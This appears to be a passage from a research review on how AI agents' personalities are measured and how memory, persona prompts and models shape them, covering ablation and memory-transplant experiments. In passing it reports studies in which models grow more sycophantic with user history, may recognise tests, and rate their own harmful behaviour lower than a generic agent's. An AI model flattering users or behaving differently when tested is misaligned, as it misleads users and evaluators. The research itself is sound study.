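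One objection to this study is that broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Much of the same team addressed this in a follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), by asking 11 models about specific intentions, such as whether they meant to turn over cards carefully in a particular game. When the questions and the task shared a conversation, the correlation between stated intentions and behavior averaged 0.40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, similar to the figure for people. The best Big Five traits reached only about 0.07 on these tasks.

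When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still showed the positive correlation. For sycophancy, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The models' stated intentions were fairly similar in the two set-ups, but their behaviour was not, which suggests that the questions had been steering it. For honesty, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Some self-reports can therefore be informative across sessions, but investigators have to establish this for each behaviour.

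Questionnaires written for humans might also ask about the wrong things. To find out, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits of language models, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers, for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He put each item to 25 models 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation, and obtained five scales with an alpha of at least 0.93. Then 151 people rated a sample of the models' answers to ordinary requests. The correlation between self-reports and these ratings averaged 0.09. For example, Llama 4 Maverick was slightly less guarded than the average model according to its self-reports, but much more guarded according to the raters.

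The ratings were noisy too, but Contreras estimates that correlations of 0.55 or more were still possible. The scales were thus highly reliable but largely invalid as measures of behaviour. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, although even that estimate is uncertain with 25 models. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar gap within individual models, where higher self-ratings on several traits went with weaker expression of those traits in realistic dilemmas.

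Blandfort and Pawar (2026) offer an explanation in *Strangers to Themselves*. They asked models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to predict how often they would do things such as give in to pressure or misuse a tool. When the models were shown only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. The models seem to answer from a general picture of AI assistants. They also predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent.

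### What scenarios and observers get wrong

Scoring the agent's behaviour avoids these problems but creates others. A scenario covers only a small part of what an agent does, and results may not extend to other scenarios. Blandfort and Pawar had new scenarios generated from the descriptions of existing tests, and a model's behaviour in the new scenarios had a correlation of only 0.14 with its behaviour in the originals. Some leading models also behaved almost identically throughout the tests of agents, which left nothing to compare. They may really be that uniform, or they may have recognised the tests.

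A trait is also hard to observe unless the task gives the model a reason to express it. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, gave five small and mid-sized models various personas and tested them through surveys, essays, social media posts and chats. Happy and sad personas were recognisable almost everywhere. Political personas were much less recognisable, partly because the chat questions were about topics such as family and music, which seldom gave the models a reason to express a political view. Someone who relied on those chats could have wrongly concluded that the models had no political leanings.

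Having observers read what the agent writes and rate its traits comes closest to measuring perceived personality, although they lack the history that the agent's own user has with it. Individual ratings are noisy. In Contreras's study, the ICC for people rating the same answer ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across scales, and he needed a median of 37 ratings per model to get usable averages.

Language models can rate far more text than people can at little cost, and overall their ratings agreed moderately with people's in that study (a correlation of 0.51). But their verbosity ratings followed word count more closely, with a correlation of 0.87 against 0.44 for people. On responsiveness (how well a model adapts to and engages with a request), the tested models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the ratings of the language model judges and at 0.18 with people's. Researchers who used only language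 models as judges might have concluded that the questionnaire was valid.

### Self-reports and observers over 18 turns

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) used both questionnaires and observers in *Stable Personas*. They chose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) as the test case and wrote personas with high, moderate and low levels of symptoms, plus a default condition with no persona. In December 2025 they tested seven models: GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek V3.2.

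In the first experiment, each model described a typical workday and completed a 12-item ADHD questionnaire, with 50 separate runs per condition. Three language models that were not given the persona rated the descriptions on the observer version of the same questionnaire. In the second experiment, the models held 1,370 conversations of 18 turns each with a neutral partner that asked simple questions. The researchers collected self-reports and observer ratings at turns 6, 12 and 18. The table gives the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 36.

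| Persona | Self-report at turns 6, 12 and 18 | Observer rating at turns 6, 12 and 18 |
|---|---|---|
| High ADHD | 28.2, 28.4, 28.4 | 17.5, 15.3, 14.0 |
| Moderate ADHD | 16.8, 17.1, 16.8 | 13.2, 11.7, 10.8 |
| Low ADHD | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| None | 14.9, 15.2, 15.3 | 1.4, 1.5, 1.8 |

The self-reports barely changed, while the observers saw the high and moderate personas fade. The decline for the high persona ranged from 1.6 points in Claude to 5.5 in GPT 5.1. The steady self-reports are unsurprising, because the models had the persona prompt whenever they filled in the questionnaire and could repeat the description without acting on it.

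The fading is less certain than the table suggests. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the conversation may have drifted towards subjects where the symptoms were less likely to appear, and that the raters may judge long texts differently from short ones. The raters also agreed less as the conversations went on, and the ICC fell from 0.83 to 0.69. Five psychologists had checked the method, and their average ratings closely matched the models', but they read only 20 workday descriptions and none of the longer conversations.

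Even so, anyone measuring a memory effect should compare agents at the same turn. If an agent is tested with its memory empty at turn 6 and with its notes at turn 18, a loss of character caused by the longer conversation could be attributed to the notes.

The condition without a persona is the closest to an agent with empty memory, and the two instruments' results differed most there. The models rated themselves at about 15, almost as high as with the moderate persona, but the observers found hardly any symptoms.

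Variation between runs differed just as sharply. Without a persona, the standard deviation of the self-reports across separate runs was 0.88 for Claude and 6.28 for DeepSeek. By the same calculation as for Robin, 95% of chance differences between two single runs fall within about 2.4 points for Claude and 17.4 for DeepSeek. If a memory raised the score by 5 points, one run in each condition could detect the change in Claude, while DeepSeek would need about 50 runs in each condition for the same precision.

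### Which differences between models survive

Questionnaires clearly distinguish models. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times each. The models differed on 19 of 20 dimensions, and repeated runs of one model resembled each other more than runs of different models did. The researchers could also identify a model from its pattern of answers and non-answers.

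Brand did not reliably predict a model's profile. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same profile, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and its Lite version differed clearly. The language of the test also changed the profiles, and the share of questions without a valid answer ranged from 2% to 38%. These differences are well above the variation between repeated runs, but they are differences in how the models describe themselves, so they are weak evidence of fixed character until behaviour confirms them.

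Most models also share a profile of high agreeableness and low neuroticism or its equivalents. Training probably explains much of it. Han and colleagues compared six models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The trained versions described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and did so more consistently. The tendency extends beyond questionnaires. Reusens and colleagues found that models had trouble staying antagonistic, careless or neurotic even when given a persona prompt with those traits. Such a disposition could make every agent seem reliably pleasant, but it can't distinguish one user's agent from another's.

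The better candidates are differences observers can see in what models write. In Contreras's data, human raters and language model judges agreed about which models were more guarded (a correlation of 0.63), more responsive (0.59), bolder (0.55) and wordier (0.53). They did not clearly agree about deference. Guardedness is the best supported because it had both the highest correlation and the most reliable human ratings.

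Blandfort and Pawar's tests of behaviour point to some further candidates. For each test, they estimated how much of the measurable variation was specific to a model rather than common to all models. About 4% of the variation in which subjects a model found difficult was model-specific, compared with up to about 97% in tests of whether agents obey a policy. These estimates are upper limits and depend on which models are compared, but they suggest looking for individual character in what agents do with rules and tools.

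None of these differences has yet been shown to persist under every persona prompt and every memory, as a fixed character would. The *Stable Personas* experiments show how much a prompt can override. In the single-run experiment, the persona accounted for about 90% of the variation in observer ratings and the model for 2.6%, although using personas as far apart as "low" and "high" makes the model's share look small. Given the same moderate persona, Claude's descriptions received an average rating of 10.0 and GPT 5.1's 18.6. If this holds for other kinds of persona, switching an agent from one model to the other could make it seem much more or less like its written description, even with an empty memory and an unchanged prompt.

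## Add or remove memory while the model and persona stay the same

Once an investigator knows how Robin behaves without notes, the next step is to add the notes and see what changes. This is an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one component of a system, here the memory, and holds the rest fixed. But notes also lengthen the prompt, and extra text can change an agent's manner regardless of its content.

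### Three arms instead of two

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 students. They then asked five models for personal advice with and without these conversations in the prompt, and measured how readily the models sided with the person asking. Real conversations raised Llama 4 Scout's agreement by 25%, and synthetic conversations, which came from no real user, raised it by 15%. If the study had compared real conversations only with an empty context, the whole increase would have seemed to come from the user's history.

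An ablation of memory therefore needs a third arm, in which neutral text of the same length takes the place of the notes. If T(M) is the average trait score with the real memory, T(N) with the neutral text and T(∅) with nothing, then

T(M) − T(∅) = [T(N) − T(∅)] + [T(M) − T(N)]

The first bracket is the effect of adding text to the prompt, and the second is the effect of what the notes contain. Only the second supports the claim that memory gives an agent its character. The neutral text should have the same format and position as the notes and contain no instructions. For Robin, dated notes about bus timetables would work.

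Safder, Gull and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of control on simulated traders in *FinPersona-Bench*. Each trader had a persona prompt and decided how much of its money to hold in cash over 200 simulated days. In one arm, the harness repeated the persona's core instructions after each day's market data. In another, it inserted a legal notice of equal length in the same place. The table gives the average distance between the trader's cash share and the target share for its persona. These results are for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a flat market, with five runs per persona. The last two columns are calculated with the formula above.

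| Persona | No added text | Legal notice | Repeated instructions | Effect of added text | Effect of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.188 | 0.191 | 0.300 | +0.003 | +0.109 |
| Cautious | 0.903 | 0.950 | 0.730 | +0.047 | −0.220 |
| Balanced | 0.409 | 0.454 | 0.394 | +0.045 | −0.060 |

Even the boilerplate legal notice had a small but statistically significant effect (p = 0.041). For the balanced trader, it hid most of the effect of the instructions. Compared with no added text, the change was only −0.015, a quarter of the effect of the content.

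Pooling the traders is also misleading. The repeated instructions moved the cautious trader closer to its target and the aggressive one further away, so they seemed to make no difference across all three personas (p = 0.890). A study of memory could make the same mistake by averaging Ana's playful agent with Ben's terse one, so it should report each agent's shift separately. Safder and colleagues call the arm with repeated instructions "memory", but the repeated text is part of the persona prompt. Their experiment is a good model for the control but provides little evidence about memory in the sense of stored experience.

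The persona prompt has to stay in the same part of the prompt in every arm. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, puts a one-paragraph user profile in the system prompt, where developers usually put the persona. The conditions without a profile have no system prompt, so any difference from the profile conditions could come from the profile or from the presence of a system prompt. The study also makes the test question a separate final message in every condition, which is worth copying because it keeps the question from merging with the text before it.

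A persona prompt can hide the effect of memory even when it is held constant. If SOUL.md already describes Robin as a tireless joker, Ana's notes can hardly make Robin more playful. An investigator should run the ablation with a short, neutral persona prompt as well as the agent's usual one.

### Elder-Sim: six agents, ten scenarios

*Elder-Sim* reports the most direct published test of memory and trait consistency. The researchers had six agents simulate three older adults and three health care providers in ten scenarios, such as reluctance to take medicine, a quarrel with adult children or a move into assisted living. Each agent went through every scenario five times, for 300 responses per condition. The researchers then used a rubric to turn the responses into Big Five scores from 1 to 5.

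Each condition added a component to the previous one. The first had only a persona prompt. The second added a memory, with a record of up to 100 recent turns and a database of dated life events, beliefs and session summaries. The third added a diagram from cognitive behavioural therapy that links a person's history to core beliefs such as "I am helpless", coping habits, and the thoughts and feelings that a situation triggers. The fourth used a model fine-tuned on 19,717 examples derived from a survey of older people in China.

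| Condition | Mean alpha | Test–retest ICC | Role discrimination | Mean reply, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt only | 0.702 | 0.856 | 83.3% | 156 |
| + memory | 0.706 | 0.871 | 88.9% | 178 |
| + belief diagram | 0.892 | 0.924 | 94.4% | 204 |
| + fine-tuning | 0.940 | 0.958 | 97.2% | 189 |

Memory made almost no difference to consistency, either within a trait (alpha) or between repeated runs (ICC). Alpha changed by at most 0.01 for each of the five traits, and it fell for extraversion. The ICC rose by 0.015, but its 95% intervals in the two conditions (0.79 to 0.91 and 0.81 to 0.92) overlap almost completely.

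The test for a change in alpha could easily have missed a modest benefit from memory, because it compared only five pairs of numbers (four degrees of freedom). The reported p-value of 1.000 is the result of a correction for six comparisons, which multiplies each p-value by six and caps it at 1, so it isn't proof that alpha stayed the same. The uncorrected value would be about 0.63.

### Why memory may separate agents without steadying them

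Role discrimination, the accuracy with which a classifier tells the agents apart, did rise, from 83.3% to 88.9%. Two agents are easy to tell apart if the distance between them is large compared with the variation within each. Suppose two agents' scores follow bell curves with the same standard deviation s, and their averages lie a distance d apart. The best possible classifier is then right with probability Φ(d/2s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 83.3% corresponds to d = 1.93s and 88.9% to d = 2.44s, so moving the averages 26% further apart would produce the whole gain, even if each agent remained as variable as before.

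Greater distance between the agents' traits should also raise the ICC, however, because the ICC compares variation between agents with variation within them. Under the same rough assumptions, it would have risen from 0.856 to about 0.90, but the observed figure was 0.871. With six agents, the difference between 0.87 and 0.90 means little, but the result is consistent with a simpler explanation, that the classifier recognised facts. An agent that keeps mentioning its hospital stay for pneumonia is easy to identify, even if it is anxious in one run and calm in the next. Users might also recognise an agent by its biography rather than its personality.

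The gain may also be due to chance. Only one of the four accuracy figures, 83.3%, is a possible share of 300 responses. The smallest number of judgements that could produce all four is 36, with 30, 32, 34 and 35 correct. If the test was that size, adding memory produced only two more correct answers.

*Elder-Sim* also did not include a neutral memory. Replies with memory were 14% longer, so the rubric scores and the classifier's results were both based on more text. If the database also kept earlier runs of a scenario, answers copied from those runs could explain the small rise in the ICC.

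The prompt already specified the traits, so memory had little left to determine. The example profile of a 72-year-old widower sets his neuroticism at 4.0 and his extraversion at 2.0, and describes him as speaking slowly and distrusting modern technology. Alpha is also a poor measure of memory's influence, because a persona prompt can produce a high alpha by itself. In Kocielnik and colleagues' follow-up study, models with persona prompts reached average alphas of 0.79 to 0.86 on a Big Five questionnaire, similar to those of people.

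The large improvement in the table came with the belief diagram. The researchers argue that remembering events keeps an agent's life story continuous but does not determine how the agent interprets them, and that choosing which memories to retrieve may even add variation. The diagram supplies the interpretation, but it is also a written account of the agent's beliefs and habits, so it functions much like a longer persona prompt. No condition had the diagram without the memory, so the experiment can't show whether memory helps an agent that already has the diagram. The last step is even harder to interpret, because the fine-tuned model apparently started from a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, while the platform's default model had 14 billion parameters.

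### A memory of past choices encourages repetition

Memory had a much clearer steadying effect on agents when it contained their own recent choices. In *mini-psych-agent*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave three models 25 psychological tasks, including gambling games and tests of working memory. One version of the agent saw only the current step of the task. Four others each saw one kind of memory as well: the whole history, the last six steps, the six most relevant steps, or summaries of earlier events followed by recent steps. The researchers kept the model and the rest of the harness the same across versions and matched the random starting conditions.

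A separate network, trained on human players, estimated how likely a person would have been to make each choice. On a scale where 0 represents random choice and 1 the average human player, the agents without memory scored 0.66 and those with memory scored 0.89. For the two models whose choice probabilities the researchers could measure, 76% to 95% of this gain came from the agents' choices becoming less random under three of the four memory designs. In one game, GPT-5.6 Luna with its full history chose the same first door as in the previous round 95.8% of the time, while the simulated human players did so about 50% of the time.

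This fits the experience-following that Xiong and colleagues observed, in which agents imitate their own stored outputs. It also suggests why *Elder-Sim* found so little. A model that is next deciding whether to be patient can copy a list of its last six choices, but a note such as "I was in hospital in 2021" gives it nothing to copy. OpenClaw's daily notes and ChatGPT's profile of the user fall somewhere between these two kinds of memory.

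Repetition is a doubtful sign of personality, though. In a task where players say whether a stimulus matches an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Luna without memory had no information about the earlier stimuli and answered "non-match" on 96.3% of trials. With its full history, its balanced accuracy rose from 49.7%, no better than chance, to 77.5%. Cao and colleagues also erased the memory between runs and used tasks with a few fixed options, so their agents could develop a habit within a game but not a manner that lasted from week to week.

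### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, varied the persona, model and memory across thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a live Reddit-like network for AI agents. They activated each agent about every 20 minutes for a week, or roughly 400 times. The control agent had OpenClaw's default files and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four agents differed from it only in their persona file, four only in their model, and four only in their operating rules, which set the agent's autonomy and whether it kept a memory. The agents could not edit their persona files.

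| What varied | Mean words per post or comment |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 92 |
| Persona file | Oracle 9, Mirror 84, Contrarian 122, Explainer 261 |
| Model | GPT 5.4 96, Qwen 3.6 Plus 144, Claude Sonnet 4.6 191, Claude Opus 4.7 216 |
| Autonomy and memory | Drifter 66, Sentinel 85, Maverick 89, Ghost 93 |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that the persona file is the dominant influence on behaviour, well ahead of the model and the operating rules. This ranking depends on how extreme a version of each factor they chose. They designed the four personas to be as distinct as possible, and some of the files dictate the behaviour that the researchers then measured. Oracle's file says that "one precise sentence beats a paragraph" and forbids questions, and Oracle wrote 9 words at a time and asked no questions. Explainer's file requires complete answers and mentions headers for long responses.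 Without these two agents, the persona group ranges only from 84 to 122 words, compared with 92 to 216 across the five models.

The trigger messages also differed. Every 20 minutes, the harness prompted the persona agents to engage in line with their persona file, while the agents with other models received no reminder. The experiment shows that an agent follows a persona file in public for a week, among thousands of other agents, but it can't establish that personas matter more than models in general.

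The relevant comparison for memory is within the last group, where the researchers tested each of two levels of autonomy with and without memory.

| | Full memory | No memory | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High autonomy | Maverick, 89.0 words | Drifter, 66.2 words | +22.8 |
| Low autonomy | Sentinel, 84.5 words | Ghost, 93.2 words | −8.7 |

The agent with memory wrote longer posts than the agent without it in one row and shorter posts in the other, for an average difference of about 7 words. Each cell contains only one agent, so we don't know how much two identically configured agents would have differed after a week. Hundreds of posts by one agent don't solve this, because they share the same history. If average post length varied among identical agents with a standard deviation of 15 words, an experiment would need about 70 agents with memory and 70 without to have an 80% chance of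 detecting a 7-word difference.

Other measures give equally inconsistent results. Questions made up 18.6% of Maverick's sentences and about 5% of the other three agents' sentences. Ghost posted in eleven communities and Sentinel in four, and Wilson and colleagues tentatively suggest that an agent without memory forms no attachment to the communities it usually visits. But Drifter, which also had no memory, posted in fewer communities than Maverick (five versus eight).

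The experiment did not cleanly control memory. Drifter and Ghost had instructions to treat every session as a fresh start, and the researchers wiped their files. But OpenClaw kept one continuing conversation per agent and condensed older material only after 200,000 tokens, so the two agents may still have had their earlier posts in the prompt. All thirteen agents also shared an instruction to save to memory the time of their last visit. Sentinel and Ghost had instructions to prefer short responses, which makes word count a poor measure of anything else in that group. A clean version of this experiment would start a new conversation at every visit, use the same trigger message throughout and run dozens of copies of each agent.

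### MemoryForge: an invented life as memory

The best results for memory come from agents with invented memories. *MemoryForge* (Tang and Guo, 2026) starts from a short description, such as a 57-year-old divorced truck driver from Texas who loves country music and fishing. A language model then invents a life that would lead to this person. It works out the social setting and the main turning points, divides the life into periods, and writes first-person memories at three levels of detail: whole periods, recurring activities and single episodes. For a 35-year-old scientist in New York, it wrote 8 period summaries, 18 recurring activities and 3 episodes. When the agent answers a question, the harness retrieves the memories that seem relevant.

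Tang and Guo tested 200 personas on PersonaGym, a benchmark with 10,000 questions in which two language models score the answers from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 Mini's overall score rose from 4.14 with only the short description in the prompt to 4.61 with the synthetic memory. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score rose from 4.54 to 4.71. In a second benchmark, where agents imitated real users asking for help with writing and other tasks, a language model judge could hardly tell the agents with memory from the humans.

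Extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. DeepPersona, an earlier method that expands a description into a long list of attributes and stories, scored below the short description on both models (3.98 and 3.89). More material about a character can therefore make the portrayal worse, although this isn't a neutral control because the added details may conflict with the original persona.

Most of the improvement on GPT-5.4 Mini was in how the agents talked. The score for linguistic habits rose from 2.27 to 4.26, about 85% of the net gain, while the score for staying consistent with the persona rose only from 4.32 to 4.55. When asked what to do when a kayak takes on water, the truck driver agent with the synthetic memory answered in drawling prose and ended with "Water don't care how tough you are." With the other methods, the agent slipped into a list of safety steps.

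The memories may have produced this effect through their style. The prompts used to generate them specify colloquial first-person prose, and a model given such prose tends to continue in the same style. To separate style from content, an experiment would need equally colloquial memories that reveal nothing about the character. Alongside the benchmark gains, GPT-5.4 Mini's score for staying civil under provocation fell from 4.97 to 4.52, a drop Tang and Guo attribute to more human directness.

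### Is such a memory a persona prompt in another form?

Tang and Guo write that their method differed from the others in testing only in the "persona prompt" in the context window. They composed the memory before the first conversation to produce the desired character, and it never changes afterwards. In the earlier notation, the update rule U does nothing, and M is as fixed as P. Another method they tested, Anthology, gives the agent a continuous first-person backstory, which would normally be called a persona prompt. On both models, its gain over the short description was a little under half that of the synthetic memory.

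Memories still differ from a persona prompt in two ways. The prompt is the same for every message, whereas the retrieval rule R selects memories to suit the question, so the truck driver may recall one part of his life at a festival and another on a river. Memories also describe events rather than dispositions, which the model has to infer. In tests on 50 of the personas, removing the detailed episodes caused the largest drops in plausible actions, characteristic speech and the justification of choices, while the broad summaries of life periods mattered especially for consistency. These summaries are the memories most like an ordinary character description. In one, the narrator says of her years in New York that she "held [her] ground", which is close to calling her assertive.

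An investigator could test both differences directly. To isolate retrieval, they could give one version of the agent a fixed selection of memories with every message, and give another the same amount of memory text chosen to suit the question. To isolate the form of the text, they could rewrite the memories as a plain description of traits, matched for length and style. If the description changed the agent's behaviour as much as the memories did, the events would have contributed nothing beyond the traits they imply.

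The same comparison works for Robin. One copy would get Ana's notes about puns and crooked shelves, a second would get a paragraph of equal length that describes Robin as playful, and a third would get the bus timetables. If the first two turned out equally playful, the notes would be acting as a persona prompt that no designer wrote. That would still support part of the claim about memory, because three months of conversation would have given Robin a persona that its original files did not contain. MemoryForge can't provide this kind of support, because somebody wrote its agents' pasts in advance.

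## Exchange memories between agents

An investigator can exchange the memories of two agents and see whether each comes to resemble the other. This tests whether notes can carry a character from one agent to another, whereas an ablation shows only whether notes change an agent. The exchange would be pointless for the two copies of Robin, because they have the same weights and persona prompt, so Ana's copy with Ben's notes would be Ben's copy. It is informative when the agents also differ in something else, such as their persona prompts, because it then shows how much a memory can change an agent whose instructions stay the same.

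### Resemblance is stronger evidence than change

Suppose agent A's persona prompt describes a reserved assistant, agent B's describes a playful one, and each agent has written its own notes. If unfamiliar text merely made agents drier, exchanging the notes would make both drier. If the notes pass on their writer's personality, A should become more playful and B less so. An exchange also changes the amount of text in the prompt less than removal does, because both agents have a memory throughout.

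The result can be expressed as a share of the distance between the two agents. Let T_R be the recipient's score with its own memory, T_D the donor's score, and T_R←D the recipient's score with the donor's memory. Then

s = (T_R←D − T_R) / (T_D − T_R)

A share of 0 means the recipient hasn't changed, and 1 means it matches the donor. A negative share means the recipient has moved away from the donor. If the donor and recipient hardly differ to begin with, the denominator is mostly noise, so the share is meaningless.

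If an agent behaves differently after its memory is altered, that alone doesn't show that it used the facts stored there. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026) altered the stored records of a simulated robot in a task about remembering colours. Exact repeats of a trial never changed the outcome (0 of 388), but changing stored numbers by the smallest possible amount, together with the procedure for inserting the change, reversed 11.9% of outcomes. Records containing a different relevant fact had no clear effect beyond that of records containing the same fact. The robot was therefore sensitive to changes in its memory, but it may not have used the facts there. It also performed close to chance, so any effect of the facts would be hard to detect.

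### Fifty agents and one authoritarian donor

The largest exchange so far took place in the simulated societies of Alisch and colleagues, where fifty agents had no assigned task. The agents could post on a public feed, send private messages and join group workspaces, and they decided what to write to memory. All ran on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, with fixed persona prompts from a published collection of synthetic Americans. The researchers ran the world ten times from the same starting point, for about 700 hours in total. They did not fix the random seeds, so the same persona could accumulate a different history in each run.

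At eleven checkpoints over 65 hours, the software copied each agent's complete state, and the researchers tested the copy outside the running world. The test therefore never entered the agent's memory or affected its neighbours. It used 40 tasks that measure personality and produced 105 scores.

For the transplants, the researchers ran a separate world with a 51st agent that had a strongly authoritarian persona. This agent's test results were about 14 standard deviations outside the range of the ordinary agents. They then gave its memory to twenty ordinary agents, which kept their own personas. They also combined the authoritarian persona with the memories that agents with those twenty personas had written in a world without the authoritarian agent. They tested each combination at ten checkpoints, in nearly 16,000 sessions.

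The table gives each combination's average distance from the centre of the crowd, which is the ordinary agents' average on all 105 scores. A distance of 1 is the farthest that the authoritarian agent was from the centre at any checkpoint. Ordinary agents are not at 0 because each differs somewhat from the average.

| Persona prompt | Memory | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
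| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.567 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.898 |

The memory transplant alone moved an ordinary agent 59% of the way from the ordinary agents' average position to the authoritarian agent's, and the persona transplant alone moved it 53%. Memory had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs. The average difference of 0.037 is statistically significant (p = 0.022) but small, about a tenth of the distance that either transplant covered.

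The standard deviation across pairs was 0.043 for twenty ordinary personas with the same authoritarian memory, and 0.075 for the authoritarian persona with twenty ordinary memories. In this group, then, which memory an agent received mattered more than which persona it had.

These results are strong evidence that a memory can greatly change an agent's test scores despite a fixed persona prompt. They are weaker evidence of how much memories usually change scores, because all twenty pairs share one donor with an extreme character. A donor with a milder persona and a more eventful history might give quite different shares.

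Distance from the centre also does not measure direction, so a recipient could reach 0.6 by becoming unusual in a different way from the donor. This is less likely because the recipients fall between the main cluster of agents and the authoritarian agent on a plot of the two main dimensions of the scores. A better measure would project each recipient's shift onto the line from its original position to the donor, so that only movement towards the donor counts.

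### Why two shares of 60% need not add to 100%

If memory accounts for 60% of the difference between two agents, the persona accounts for the other 40%, provided that each factor contributes a fixed amount regardless of the other. Checking this requires a crossed design, which tests every combination of persona and memory. Here is a hypothetical example with agents A and B, scored for playfulness from 1 to 5.

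| | Memory A | Memory B |
|---|---|---|
| Persona A | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Persona B | 3.2 | 4.0 |

The agents differ by 2.0 points. Giving A the memory of B raises its score by 1.3, or 65% of the difference, and giving it the persona of B raises it by 1.2, or 60%. But both changes together raise it by 2.0 and not by 2.5. The shortfall is the interaction:

4.0 − 3.3 − 3.2 + 2.0 = −0.5

Memory B adds 1.3 points under persona A and 0.8 under persona B, an average of 1.05. Persona B adds 1.2 points with memory A and 0.7 with memory B, an average of 0.95. The averages add up to the full 2.0 points only because averaging splits the interaction evenly between the two factors. This even split is a convention, so the separate effects should appear beside the averages.

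A negative interaction may occur because memory B already contains the jokes that persona B would have prompted, so the effects of the two changes partly overlap. It may also occur because the scale compresses high scores, in which case a third source of playfulness would also add little.

The interaction is harder to measure than the averaged contributions. If repeated sessions have a standard deviation of 0.20, as in the earlier example of Robin's noise floor, then with 20 sessions per combination the margin of error is about ±0.09 for each averaged contribution and about ±0.18 for the interaction. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the averaged contributions would take four times as many sessions.

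Applied to the four distances in the experiment, the same calculation gives an interaction of −0.086 and averaged contributions of 0.374 for memory and 0.337 for persona. Here, though, the interaction may be an effect of geometry. Suppose that memory changes one set of scores and persona an entirely different set, by equal amounts. By Pythagoras's theorem, each change alone covers 1/√2, or 71%, of the total distance, although neither influences the other. With the observed distances, two such unrelated effects would put the full authoritarian agent at about

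√(0.604² + 0.567² − 0.187²) = 0.81

The actual figure is 0.90. Two independent effects could produce this if they shifted a few of the same scores in the same direction, so the distances can't show whether persona and memory interact.

Designs that change one factor at a time can't show this either. Wilson and colleagues varied the persona files of their Moltbook agents separately from the memory settings, so they did not observe the effect of a given memory under different personas. Yet interactions can be very large. In Fraile Navarro's sessions, the persona survived the loss of its prompt after a rich conversation with a human, but after a single automated check-in it survived in none of the ten sessions. The effects of the prompt and the history in these sessions depended on each other.

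### Transplants in the running world

Test scores may not predict how an agent behaves among other agents, so Alisch and colleagues also swapped two agents' memories and restarted the authoritarian agent's world from its final state. Each agent kept its own persona prompt but received the other's memory (M) and conversation history (C), so any effect could come from the recent conversation rather than the notes in memory.

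By then the authoritarian agent had become inactive. An ordinary agent given its memory and history also did nothing on the platforms for 24 hours, while an unchanged copy of the ordinary agent took 49 actions. In the reverse swap, the authoritarian persona with the ordinary agent's memory and history took four actions. In every turn, the text each agent generated before acting or stopping was closer to the donor's text than to what the agent wrote with its own memory and history. However, inactivity is a poor test of character, because an agent can continue a record of inactivity without sharing any trait with the agent that produced it.

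In another exchange, two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, swapped states. With her own state, Jacquelynn sent 53 messages over the comparison period, all to her regular partner. With Leonard's state she sent 1,148, of which 37% went to his former regular partners and 10% to hers. Mary, one of Leonard's partners, sent him 574 messages without the exchange. After it, she sent him none and sent Jacquelynn 30.

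The researchers combined these cases and also exchanged persona prompts between the two active agents. They measured expressed traits from the internal activity of a separate language model as it read the agents' messages. The table gives the average share s for several kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Memory and history exchanged (four agents) | Persona exchanged (two agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Use of private messages or public posts | 0.93 | 0.13 |
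| Text generated before acting | 0.59 | −0.9 |
| Expressed traits | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| Actions per hour | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Items read per hour | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The agents' activity level followed the persona about as closely as it followed the memory and history, but what they wrote and where they wrote it followed the memory and history far more. Memory's advantage looks larger here than in the test battery, where only the stored memory changed, and the added conversation history may be the reason. Six transplants among four agents from one world are too few to settle this. In one transplant, the recipient also overshot its donor's message rate by so much that its share was 4.7.

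The experiment measures how far a memory moves an agent's test results and activity, but not whether users would perceive a different personality, because no people took part in the tests. A shift of 60% across 105 scores could be obvious to a user, or it could consist mostly of changes that nobody would notice in conversation. Mary's behaviour is the closest evidence of an outside reaction, but Mary is also a language model and may just have answered whoever wrote to her.

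### A memory carries its author's persona

The authoritarian agent wrote its memory under an authoritarian persona prompt, and a persona affects what an agent does, what it writes down and how it words the note. Alisch and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example that an anxious agent is more likely than a task-focused one to record that others ignored it. If the authoritarian agent filled its notes with judgements about order and obedience, the agents that received them were given something close to a second persona prompt.

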